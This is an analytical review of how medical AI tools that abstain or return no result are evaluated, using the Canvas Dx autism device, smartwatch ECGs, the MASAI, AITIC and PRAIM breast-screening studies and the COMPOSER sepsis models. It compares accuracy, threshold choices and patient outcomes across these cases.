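*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) explains how Cognoa chose the thresholds. The company and the FDA agreed that the positive predictive value had to exceed 65% and the negative predictive value 85%. Cognoa then compared combinations of predictive values and no-result rates on its development data. The study's objectives included measuring the no-result rate but set no limit on it.

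In the pivotal study, which was the main evidence for the marketing application, up to three specialists diagnosed each of 425 children without seeing the device's result.

| Device result | Autism | No autism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

Canvas Dx gave no result for 68% of the children. Among the other 135, its positive predictive value was 81% and its negative predictive value was 98%, both well above their targets.

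Developmental conditions were about equally common among children without a result (91%) and children with one (90%), though Megerian and colleagues connect the 91% figure with complex cases. The two groups differed in the type of condition. Canvas Dx gave no result for 78% of children with a developmental condition other than autism, compared with 48% of those with autism. The specialists do not seem to have found the children without a result much harder to diagnose. They were "completely certain" of the diagnosis for 64% of the autistic children without a result and 71% of those with a positive one, a difference that could be due to chance.

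### The same children counted three ways

A table like the one above, with three possible test results and two true diagnoses, is called a 3-by-2 table. Sensitivity and specificity are defined for tests with only two possible results, so researchers have to decide what to do with the middle row.

When a device returns no result for some patients, researchers can leave those patients out of the accuracy calculation. They can also count every such case as an error, with an ill patient recorded as a false negative and a healthy one as a false positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends this as a conservative "intention to diagnose" approach. A third option is to use the follow-up findings, which gives the combined performance of the device and the specialists.

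| Treatment of the 290 children | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.4% (63 of 64) | 78.9% (56 of 71) |
| Counted as errors | 51.6% (63 of 122) | 18.5% (56 of 303) |
| Counted by the specialists' diagnosis | 99.2% (121 of 122) | 95.0% (288 of 303) |

The last row is too optimistic, because the specialists' majority diagnosis was also the standard for judging the device and so could not be counted as wrong. A single specialist can be wrong, and the majority overruled the first specialist for about 12% of the children. If one specialist missed 12% of the 58 autistic children without a result, sensitivity would be 93%.

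Some children who get no result would also never reach a specialist. Megerian and colleagues report that about 60% of American children who fail a developmental screening test get neither a referral nor a diagnosis in primary care. If the same proportion never reached a specialist after a "no result", and specialists correctly diagnosed the rest, sensitivity would be 71%.

Megerian and colleagues also say that sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5% if the device could not abstain. These figures count every abstention as an error, which assumes that the device would be wrong about all 290 children if forced to answer. Tossing a coin for each of them would give a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 57%. The device's actual accuracy if forced to answer depends on the scores inside the abstention band, which the 3-by-2 table does not contain.

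### Whether abstentions should count as errors

The intention-to-diagnose approach became known through research on CT scans of the coronary arteries, where calcium deposits can make a vessel unreadable. According to NEJM Clinician, researchers usually left these vessels out, or counted them all as positive or all as negative, which can overstate accuracy. In 2012 Schuetz and colleagues instead built 3-by-2 tables from 26 studies.

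The way unreadable results are counted affects the reported accuracy. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a study of candidates for heart valve replacement, 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. The positive predictive value was 56% without these vessels and 27% with them, and the negative predictive value was 95% either way. This is consistent with counting every unreadable vessel as positive. The published rates imply a sensitivity of roughly 75% if the unreadable vessels are excluded, 80% if they count as positive and just under 60% if they count as errors.

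Not everyone accepts the strict count as the best estimate. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* uses the strict count but calls it a "worst case scenario". *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed the 26 studies with a model that treats unreadable scans as missing data, and got estimates close to those found by excluding the unreadable scans.

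Leaving missing results out of the accuracy calculation makes sense when a scan is unreadable for reasons unrelated to what it would have shown, but not when a device has a deferral band. Canvas Dx gives no result when a child's score is in the middle, so the missing answers are the ones most likely to have been wrong. A parent can use accuracy figures that exclude them to judge how far to trust a positive or negative result, but a clinic can't use those figures to work out how many of its autistic patients the device will identify.

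Under STARD 2015, the standard checklist for reports of diagnostic accuracy studies, authors should explain how they handled indeterminate results and tabulate test results against true diagnoses. Its 2025 extension, STARD-AI, adds AI-specific items, such as those on datasets and fairness. Neither checklist specifies the right way to count indeterminate results, but a complete 3-by-2 table lets readers apply any method. The FDA's rules for autism diagnosis aids require the label to give sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, and to explain how the company chose its cut-offs, but do not specifically mention the no-result rate.

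### Inconclusive readings from watches and handheld devices

Some watches and handheld devices record a simple electrocardiogram (ECG) and check it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. If the software cannot classify a recording, it reports the result as inconclusive or unclassified.

*Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* tested three watches on 200 patients, half of them with atrial fibrillation. The Apple Watch did not classify 19 recordings (9.5%). Four were of poor quality, five showed a heart rate below 50 or above 150 beats per minute, and ten were inconclusive for other reasons. Sensitivity was 93% without these recordings and 87% if they count as errors, and specificity was 99% and 86%. (The article gives the first pair as 99% sensitivity and 93% specificity, but its own counts show the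 reverse.)

Racine and colleagues found a bigger gap in a larger study of the Apple Watch, with 734 patients, according to *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches*. Counting unclassified recordings as errors lowered sensitivity from 88% to 69% and specificity from 98% to 81%. These figures imply that about 18% of recordings were unclassified, nearly twice the share in the smaller study. A no-result rate, like an operating point, can therefore change from one group of patients to another.

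The same review describes a comparison of devices in 222 patients. The Withings ScanWatch and the Kardia 6L both had a sensitivity of 100% on the recordings they could interpret, but the ScanWatch failed to interpret 5% of recordings and the Kardia 31%. Sensitivity alone does not reflect this difference, so a pooled sensitivity such as the 94.8% in *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* is hard to use without the rate of inconclusive readings.

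In *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings*, Weidlich, Mannhart and colleagues (2023) say that manufacturers' algorithms return inconclusive results too often to be clinically useful. They had an interest in that conclusion because they were testing a replacement algorithm from PulseAI, a company that employs some of them.

An inconclusive ECG is often easy to resolve by having a person read the saved recording. *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning* describes a study of the Kardia Band, an Apple Watch attachment, in patients awaiting treatment to restore a normal rhythm. The software could not read 57 of 169 recordings (34%). Heart-rhythm specialists read those 57 with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 80%. Counting the unreadable recordings as missed cases would badly understate the accuracy that a clinic with such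 specialists could achieve, but it would be about right for someone at home who ignores the inconclusive result.

### Ungradable retinal photographs

In diabetic eye screening, the no-result rate depends largely on how staff take the photographs. Among the US veterans studied by Lee and colleagues, the rate was 16% in Seattle but 2% in Atlanta, where staff routinely dilated pupils. The rate for Canvas Dx depends instead on where Cognoa sets the device's thresholds.

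Lee and colleagues treated every ungradable photograph as a case of retinopathy. Treating a "no result" as a positive call describes the workload correctly if the screening service sends all these patients for an eye examination, but it also counts the software as having found disease in photographs it could not assess. If retinopathy were as common among these patients as among the rest, only about one in six of them would have it.

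### Routine use and new thresholds

Later studies of Canvas Dx found much lower no-result rates. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorised products, reports that 63% of the first 254 children prescribed it received a positive or negative result. Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026), in *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, tried it with 28 children in a specialist clinic in Washington.

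| Children | Share with autism | No result | Sensitivity, no result left out | Sensitivity, no result counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal study, 425 | 29% | 68% | 98% | 52% |
| First prescriptions, 254 | 55% | 37% | 99% | 79% |
| Specialist clinic, 28 | 68% | 21% | 94% | 84% |

Sensitivity among the decided cases is nearly the same in the first two rows, but the share of autistic children whom the device identified rises by 27 percentage points. The positive predictive value also rises, from 81% to 92%. Prevalence explains that increase almost exactly, because the pivotal study's rates would give 93% in a group where 55% of children have autism.

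Higher autism prevalence explains only part of the fall in the no-result rate. Canvas Dx abstains less often on autistic children, but at the pivotal study's abstention rates for autistic and non-autistic children, it would still have given no result for about 61% of the 254 children, rather than the observed 37%. Clearer symptoms or an updated algorithm could account for the rest of the fall.

The evidence from routine use is also weaker. For the 254 prescriptions, specialists judged each case from the same questionnaires and videos that the algorithm used, without examining the child. In the Washington clinic, the specialists examined the children but could see the device's result, which may have influenced them. The clinic's sample was only 28 children, so the true no-result rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

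In April 2025 the FDA cleared a "predetermined change control plan" for Canvas Dx, which lets Cognoa change the thresholds, retrain on new data and add questions of the existing kind without a new application (FDA, 2025). The stated aim of new thresholds is to give more children a result while maintaining or improving the predictive values. Cognoa has to test each change, and a significant change outside the plan still requires a new application. The company did no new clinical testing for the 2025 submission. Four months later the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in general. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises that guidance.

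This arrangement makes thresholds easier to correct when the patient population changes. It also means that a published study may report accuracy for thresholds that are no longer in use.

Holding predictive values steady is a limited safeguard, because they depend on prevalence. In the data from the first prescriptions, looser thresholds would have reduced the number of children without a result from 94 to 49, with a positive predictive value of 85%, above the 81% in the pivotal study. But if sensitivity and the false positive rate stayed the same in a population where 29% of children have autism, the positive predictive value would be only about 65%, roughly the minimum that Cognoa and the FDA originally agreed on. A company that tunes thresholds on data from specialist clinics could therefore set them too loosely for primary care.

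### The cost of waiting for a specialist

When the FDA announced the product's first authorisation in 2021, it mentioned cases with no result when discussing the risks, and warned that misdiagnosis and missed diagnosis can delay treatment. The delay can be long, since families wait up to 18 months between a first screening and a specialist's diagnosis, according to Megerian and colleagues. The wait at the Washington clinic was more than 12 months when Resnik and colleagues did their study.

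The harm from a "no result" depends on what would have happened without the device. If the doctor would have referred the child anyway, the harm is small as long as the doctor still does so at once. It is much greater if the doctor waits for the result before referring, or takes the lack of a result as reassurance. In the pivotal study, one in five children without a result had autism.

Megerian and colleagues argue that giving a third of children an answer in primary care could shorten the wait to see a specialist for everyone else. The number of children who need a specialist would probably fall by less than a third, because many of those with a negative result would still need one. Of the 57 children with a negative result, 42 had another developmental condition and one had autism.

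The main argument for abstention is that a forced answer may be worse than a delay. In the prescription data, the looser thresholds would have given 45 more children an answer, but 16 of those answers (36%) would have been wrong, compared with 6% of the answers the device gave. Thirteen of the 16 errors would have been false positives, and three would have been missed cases of autism.

Doctors may do better than that. Their diagnoses were available for 39 of the children without a result, and 30 of those diagnoses (77%) matched the specialists' judgment. But nobody knows how doctors did on the other children without a result, and the 39 may have been easier to diagnose.

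If missing a case of autism is ten times as bad as a false positive, the 16 errors are as bad as 43 false positives, or about one for each child who gets an earlier answer. For a family whose doctor can make the diagnosis within weeks, an earlier answer would not justify that risk. For a family facing a year's wait, it might, particularly since all 15 children with false positives in the pivotal study had another condition for which similar early help could be useful. The same thresholds are therefore unlikely to suit both families.

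Shortening the follow-up would reduce the burden of abstention without adding errors. One way is to help primary care doctors make the diagnosis themselves. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) describes combining Canvas Dx with a programme that does this.

When a device returns neither a positive nor a negative result, another option is to use the score it has already calculated. For these children, Canvas Dx now reports whether the likelihood of autism is low, moderate or high. In a development dataset of 261 children, Resnik and colleagues report that 5%, 25% and 35% of the children in these groups, respectively, had autism. A clinic could see the high-likelihood children first, but some children in the low group also have autism and should not lose their place in the queue.

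## Prospective studies and randomised trials of patient care

Several screening programmes and hospitals have used AI to route patients in practice, and a few have followed those patients long enough to count later cancers or deaths. Most of these systems sort patients by predicted risk rather than deferring cases when the AI is unsure.

### Risk routing and uncertainty deferral

Suppose an AI estimates a 0.1% chance of breast cancer for one woman, 40% for a second and 98% for a third. A system that defers when it is uncertain clears the woman at 0.1%, recalls the woman at 98% and sends only the woman at 40% to radiologists. A system that routes by risk gives the woman at 0.1% one reader or none, and the other two women more. The mammogram at 98% therefore gets the least human attention when the system defers by uncertainty and the most when it routes by risk.

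The two approaches can be identical when predicted risk is very low, because such a prediction is also a confident negative. A trial of risk routing can therefore provide fairly direct evidence about letting the AI clear women by itself, but almost none about letting it recall them by itself.

The table classifies three breast screening systems (MASAI in Sweden, AITIC in Spain and PRAIM in Germany) and two sepsis systems from the University of California San Diego.

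| System | Basis for routing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Predicted risk | One radiologist for most women, two for the highest-risk tenth |
| AITIC | Predicted risk | The AI alone for low-risk women, two radiologists for the rest |
| PRAIM | The AI's confidence, taken from a risk score | Radiologists, for every woman |
| COMPOSER | Whether the patient resembles the training data, then predicted risk | Nurses and doctors, with no alert if the patient looks unfamiliar |
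| COMPOSER-LLM | As COMPOSER, plus a deferral band | A language model decides whether scores in the band lead to an alert |

Reviews often combine the two approaches. The 2026 meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* puts uncertainty deferral and MASAI's rule in one "triage" group. In that group, cancer detection barely changed (ratio 1.02, 95% CI 0.98 to 1.07) and recalls fell by 11%. The detection results agreed closely between studies because each study had calibrated its threshold to preserve the programme's previous sensitivity, so their agreement is little evidence that a threshold would work without local calibration.

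*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against using its own pooled result for three prospective studies, because the studies used AI in different ways. In MASAI, the AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, it replaced one of two radiologists, and in the Korean AI-STREAM study, it assisted a single reader.

### MASAI and the choice between one reader and two

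MASAI is the only large randomised trial among these studies. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe its rule for choosing between one and two readers in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Transpara 1.7, the older version in the Norwegian comparison, scored mammograms from 1 to 10 and was calibrated so that about a tenth of them received each score. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

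Radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's risk score for every mammogram. For scores of 8 to 10, they could see the AI's marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them. The software also flagged the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Because MASAI tested these aids together with the routing, its results cannot show how much the routing contributed.

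*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, with two years of follow-up. The table combines these results with counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
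|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase them by more than 20%, and it narrowly did. A trial would need more than a million women to demonstrate a true reduction of 12%. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but each difference could be due to chance.

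The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it comes from extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. A gap of 65 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Without AI, some of the extra cancers would probably have been found in a later screening round. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm.

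*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel, describes the benefit as real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This makes overdiagnosis less likely than if most had been early cancers confined to the milk ducts, but still possible. If the additional cancers were ones that would otherwise have been found later, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later screening rounds. The trial has not yet reported on those rounds, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* lists long-term outcomes among the open questions.

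The workload result is clearer. In the trial's safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (46,345 versus 83,231). Recall rates were 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

MASAI used one fixed cut-off for double reading, the developer's threshold for a score of 10. The researchers chose the cut-off for flagging the top 1%, 9.8, from the scores of the local screening population. All the mammograms came from one model of GE machine, so the trial did not test whether either cut-off would work on other equipment.

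The design limits the damage from a badly placed threshold. A woman whose score falls from 10 to 9 loses a second reader, but a radiologist still reads her mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is roughly the most that detection would fall if a new scanner pushed every score below 10. The loss could be larger, though, because radiologists might read less carefully when they saw low scores and would see fewer of the AI's marks.

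### When no radiologist reads the low-risk mammograms

The AITIC study in Córdoba, Spain, tested a bolder form of risk routing in 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, Transpara 1.7 cleared every woman in its low-risk category, and two radiologists with AI support read the other mammograms. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the study in *Nature Medicine* on 19 March 2026, and Allegretto summarises the results in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

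| Result | Double reading without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Mammograms read by radiologists | 100% | 36% |

Each mammogram went through both strategies, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an account by the manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical. This paired design makes the comparison precise, because differences between groups of women cannot affect it. Radiologists still read the low-risk mammograms as part of standard screening, so no woman depended on the AI alone. The study shows what would have happened if nobody had read those mammograms.

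Detection and recall both rose by about 15%. Since rule-out can only lower both, the increase must have come from the remaining third of mammograms, where radiologists had the AI's support. At least 2% of those mammograms showed cancer, compared with less than 1% of all mammograms, so the study cannot separate the prevalence effect described earlier from the effect of the AI's marks.

For each additional cancer detected, the strategy recalled about six more women who did not have cancer. Almost all of the increase came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. Neither changed significantly with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast. Radiologists could skip a similar share of mammograms with both methods, 62% with two-dimensional images and 66% with tomosynthesis. A threshold can therefore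 reduce workload by a similar amount on two kinds of image without producing the same results on both.

ScreenPoint Medical reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. In ten of the 11 cases, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer. The difference of 43 does not match the detection rates, which imply about 31 more cancers with AI, so the two comparisons may count different cases. Even if all 11 cancers had been in the low-risk category, they would amount to about one in 1,800 of the women cleared. However, a cancer that both strategies missed becomes known only when a doctor diagnoses it later.

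The strategy also found 35% more cancers confined to the milk ducts, compared with 10% more invasive cancers, so overdiagnosis is a concern too. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers use without a radiologist.

The study used the product's own low-risk boundary. In MASAI, the low-risk category of the same Transpara version covered scores of 1 to 7, which should include about 70% of mammograms. If the Spanish category was the same, its 64% share means that scores in Córdoba were slightly higher than expected from the calibration. A shift toward lower scores would be more dangerous, because no human would read a mammogram with cancer that fell into the low-risk category.

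Risk routing can also change how soon a woman gets further tests. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, researchers at a hospital for underserved patients used Mirai, a model that predicts breast cancer risk, to select women for faster follow-up. Using 114,229 local mammograms, they set the threshold beforehand at the top 10% of scores because the clinic could handle that many women. This kind of threshold is chosen to limit workload, and the sensitivity results from that choice. Radiologists did not use the scores to interpret the images.

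### PRAIM and the AI's confident labels

PRAIM comes closest to uncertainty deferral in breast screening. Its software, from Vara, labelled some mammograms "normal" and others suspicious, and gave no label when it was not confident. It showed the suspicious label only as a "safety net", after a radiologist had judged the mammogram normal, and then prompted the radiologist to look again at a marked area.

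Radiologists in PRAIM read every mammogram, whether or not it had a label. The study therefore tested how confident labels affected radiologists, whereas the earlier replay by Leibig and colleagues assumed that the AI would make the confident decisions itself.

The study compared 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist had read with the AI software with 201,079 whose radiologists had not used it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports these results per 1,000 women:

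| Result | With AI, raw | Without AI, raw | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the AI software. They could see the "normal" labels in their list of cases, and some read those cases with the software, then switched to another program for the rest. The AI group therefore contained more easy cases. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave the most weight to cases that could plausibly have ended up in either group, given which two radiologists read the mammogram and whether the AI had labelled it normal.

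After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recall was no longer higher. Several checks supported the detection result. In one, the researchers replaced the real use of AI with a placebo, and the apparent benefit almost vanished. But whether recall was higher or lower with AI depends on the statistical model, so PRAIM is weaker evidence about false alarms than a randomised trial of the same size would be.

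The safety net led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all cancers in the AI group. The researchers say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have flagged some of them. Radiologists rejected the warnings for other women, and only follow-up will show how many of them had cancer.

The "normal" label was usually right. In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 women with this label. They recalled 1,905 of these women, so about one recall in 95 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in six recalls among the other women.

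These figures may be a sign of automation bias. Among women with a "normal" label, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group, where they read without the AI software. If the label made them less attentive, they would find fewer of the AI's mistakes. But the numbers are small (20 and 25 cancers), and the comparison does not adjust for differences between radiologists. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of these women, which does not suggest that they were ignoring the images.

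The researchers used the study's data to calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms labelled "normal". Radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher. The calculation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining mammograms as they did in the live study. There, the median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms labelled "normal" and 30 seconds for those with no label. The study did not measure reading times in the control group, so the label's effect on speed is unknown.

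Vara set the thresholds before the study, using separate data representative of German screening. It aimed to label 60% of mammograms normal and 1.5% suspicious. Across 12 sites and five makes of machine, the actual shares were 56.7% and 1.5%, so the workload was close to the plan. However, Vara updated the AI models three times during the study, so the results are averages over several versions. PRAIM did not compare different thresholds.

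The study also had no data on interval cancers when it was published. Cancers confined to the milk ducts accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women in the adjusted results. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

### A sepsis model that calls patients indeterminate

COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis, abstains for a different reason. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed it to give no prediction for patients unlike those in its training data. This is the novelty rejection described earlier, and it can also catch wrong entries and records with too many missing measurements. Every hour, the model goes through these steps:

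1. A network condenses the patient's vital signs, blood results and other data into a shorter list of numbers.
2. The model compares this list with two reference sets from the training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
3. If the list is too unlike both sets, the result is "indeterminate".
4. Otherwise, a second network calculates a risk score, and a score above a threshold sets off an alert.

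The model calculates the share of examples in each reference set that are at least as unusual as the new patient. It abstains if the share is 5% or less for both sets. Suppose each set has 1,000 examples. If 30 of the sepsis examples and 12 of the others are at least as unusual, the shares are 3% and 1.2%, and the patient is indeterminate. If 80 of the sepsis examples were at least as unusual, that share would be 8% and the patient would get a score.

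The 5% is not the share of patients the model rejects. The researchers chose examples for the reference sets based on how much data was missing and how badly the model had misjudged each example. In more than 6 million hourly predictions, the model abstained on about 20% of hours for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. Across six groups of patients, a median of 1.1% of those with sepsis were indeterminate for the whole period before their diagnosis.

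COMPOSER has no deferral band. When a patient resembles those in its training data, it either issues an alert or does not, however close the score is to the threshold. Abstaining therefore does not help these patients when their scores are borderline, but it could still make results more consistent in a new hospital by excluding patients whose scores are unreliable.

The researchers fixed one threshold for intensive care and another for emergency departments, each at the level that gave 80% sensitivity in the San Diego training data. They then applied both thresholds to later patients in San Diego and to patients at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The table gives results per hour.

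| Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, intensive care | 80.1% | 93.0% | 38.0% |
| San Diego, intensive care, later | 79.3% | 93.6% | 35.5% |
| Emory, intensive care | 78.9% | 90.7% | 24.3% |
| San Diego, emergency | 78.1% | 93.5% | 20.1% |
| San Diego, emergency, later | 80.0% | 92.4% | 20.8% |
| Emory, emergency | 70.5% | 94.7% | 13.4% |

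The operating point changed little except in Emory's emergency department, where sensitivity was about eight to ten points lower than in San Diego's. That stability is encouraging, especially in intensive care, but it may be partly due to COMPOSER's input layer, which reduces the weight of old measurements. Measuring what abstention adds would require comparing COMPOSER with a version that has the same layer but never abstains.

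The same problem affects the claim about false alarms. At Emory, COMPOSER produced 78% to 86% fewer false alarms than an ordinary network. This is much better than abstaining on a random 20% of hours, which would remove about 20% of false alarms, but some of the reduction may come from parts of COMPOSER other than abstention. The ordinary network's reported positive predictive value of 23% in intensive care is also hard to reconcile with its other figures. Its specificity there was 67% and sepsis was present in about 3% of hours, so its positive predictive value could not exceed about 9%.

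COMPOSER also abstains without deferring, because an indeterminate result has no clear next step. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not readily obvious" how users should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate patients by risk score and amount of missing data, then recommending further tests where appropriate.

### Mortality before and after COMPOSER

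Two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER on 7 December 2022. When a patient's score exceeded the threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's record saw an alert with the main reasons for it. An indeterminate result produced no alert. The nurse could respond to an alert by reporting that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses chose to notify a doctor for more than half of the alerts.

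Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the launch of COMPOSER with 1,152 from the five months after. They used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without COMPOSER, allowing for the season, COVID-19, the number of patients and how ill they were.

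| Result | Before | Expected without COMPOSER | Observed with COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full package of sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics within the target time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Transfers to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The estimated fall in mortality is 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 deaths avoided. More than half of that fall depends on the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen from 10.3% to 11.4%. The unadjusted drop from 10.3% to 9.5% could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Even with the adjustment, about four more deaths would have made the result statistically insignificant. The fall was significant at the hospital for underserved patients but not at the specialist referral hospital.

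The number of alerts is another reason for caution about the estimate of 22 deaths avoided. There were 235 alerts a month, or about 1,100 during the study. If 20% were correct, as in earlier testing, at most about 220 patients with sepsis received a correct alert. At the expected mortality of 11.4%, about 25 of them would have died, so avoiding 22 deaths in this group would mean preventing nearly all of those deaths. Either the alerts were more accurate in practice, they reached much sicker patients than average, other patients benefited too, or the estimate is too high. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the launch may have made staff more aware of sepsis.

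Earlier antibiotics are one proposed explanation for the lower mortality. Patients received antibiotics sooner when a nurse chose to notify a doctor. For an 80-year-old man with typical values, the expected time to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse notified a doctor and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses presumably notified doctors about the patients who most clearly had an infection, and those patients would probably have been treated sooner anyway.

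This design cannot show how much of the benefit, if any, came from abstention. The departments introduced the whole system at once, together with staff training and regular feedback, and no group used COMPOSER without its "indeterminate" result. If abstention improved survival, the most plausible explanation is that it reduced false alarms, so nurses took the remaining alerts more seriously. To test this, hospitals could randomly assign shifts or departments to use COMPOSER with or without the familiarity check. They would also need to follow patients with sepsis whose results were indeterminate, because a missing alert could delay their treatment.

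Other evidence suggests that sepsis alerts can help even when the model does not abstain. Boussina and colleagues describe two studies. A randomised trial of another sepsis model in 142 patients found lower mortality, and a study of the TREWS model at five hospitals found lower mortality when a clinician confirmed the alert. In 2021, Shashikumar and colleagues wrote that no existing sepsis model had a built-in way to detect unfamiliar patients.

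The San Diego team fixed the threshold to give 80% sensitivity. Before the launch, doctors reviewed the model's output in a silent trial, and the team adjusted the algorithm in response. During the study, the team checked performance every two weeks and never had to retrain the model. The team did not compare thresholds or measure harms such as unnecessary antibiotics in patients without sepsis.

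### A deferral band for sepsis alerts

Boussina and colleagues called for randomised trials at several centres, but the next studies changed the model instead. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version, COMPOSER-LLM, which has a true deferral band. Scores of 0.75 or more set off an alert and scores below 0.5 do not. For scores in between, a language model searches the doctors' notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it. The system sends an alert if sepsis is among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

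The system defers to a further test that uses information the original score lacks. The researchers ran it on live patients for six weeks in 2024 without showing anyone the alerts. Its sensitivity was 70.8%, the same as that of the original COMPOSER with a single threshold of 0.6. The positive predictive value rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, and false alarms fell by about three quarters.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the scoring rule favoured the new system. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five explanations, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis was ranked first. The test also included only patients who had scored above 0.5 at least once, so the sensitivity leaves out patients with sepsis who never did. However, two doctors reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those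 patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so some of these alerts could have been useful.

The hospitals later switched to the new version for real alerts. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the eight months after the switch with the 20 months before it. Staff answered "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of alerts after the switch, down from 25–30%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 minutes to 112, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract does not report mortality or other patient outcomes.

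Staff rejected a smaller share of alerts after the switch, but the abstract's figures imply that they rejected more alerts each month, about 50 compared with about 35 before. The abstract reports 2,539 alerts before the switch and 1,978 in the shorter period after it, so the monthly average rose from about 127 to 247. Lowering the bottom of the band from 0.6 to 0.5 could have contributed to this rise by letting more patients qualify for an alert. But the earlier average of 127 is well below the 235 a month that Boussina and colleagues reported for the first five months, so the two studies may have counted alerts differently.

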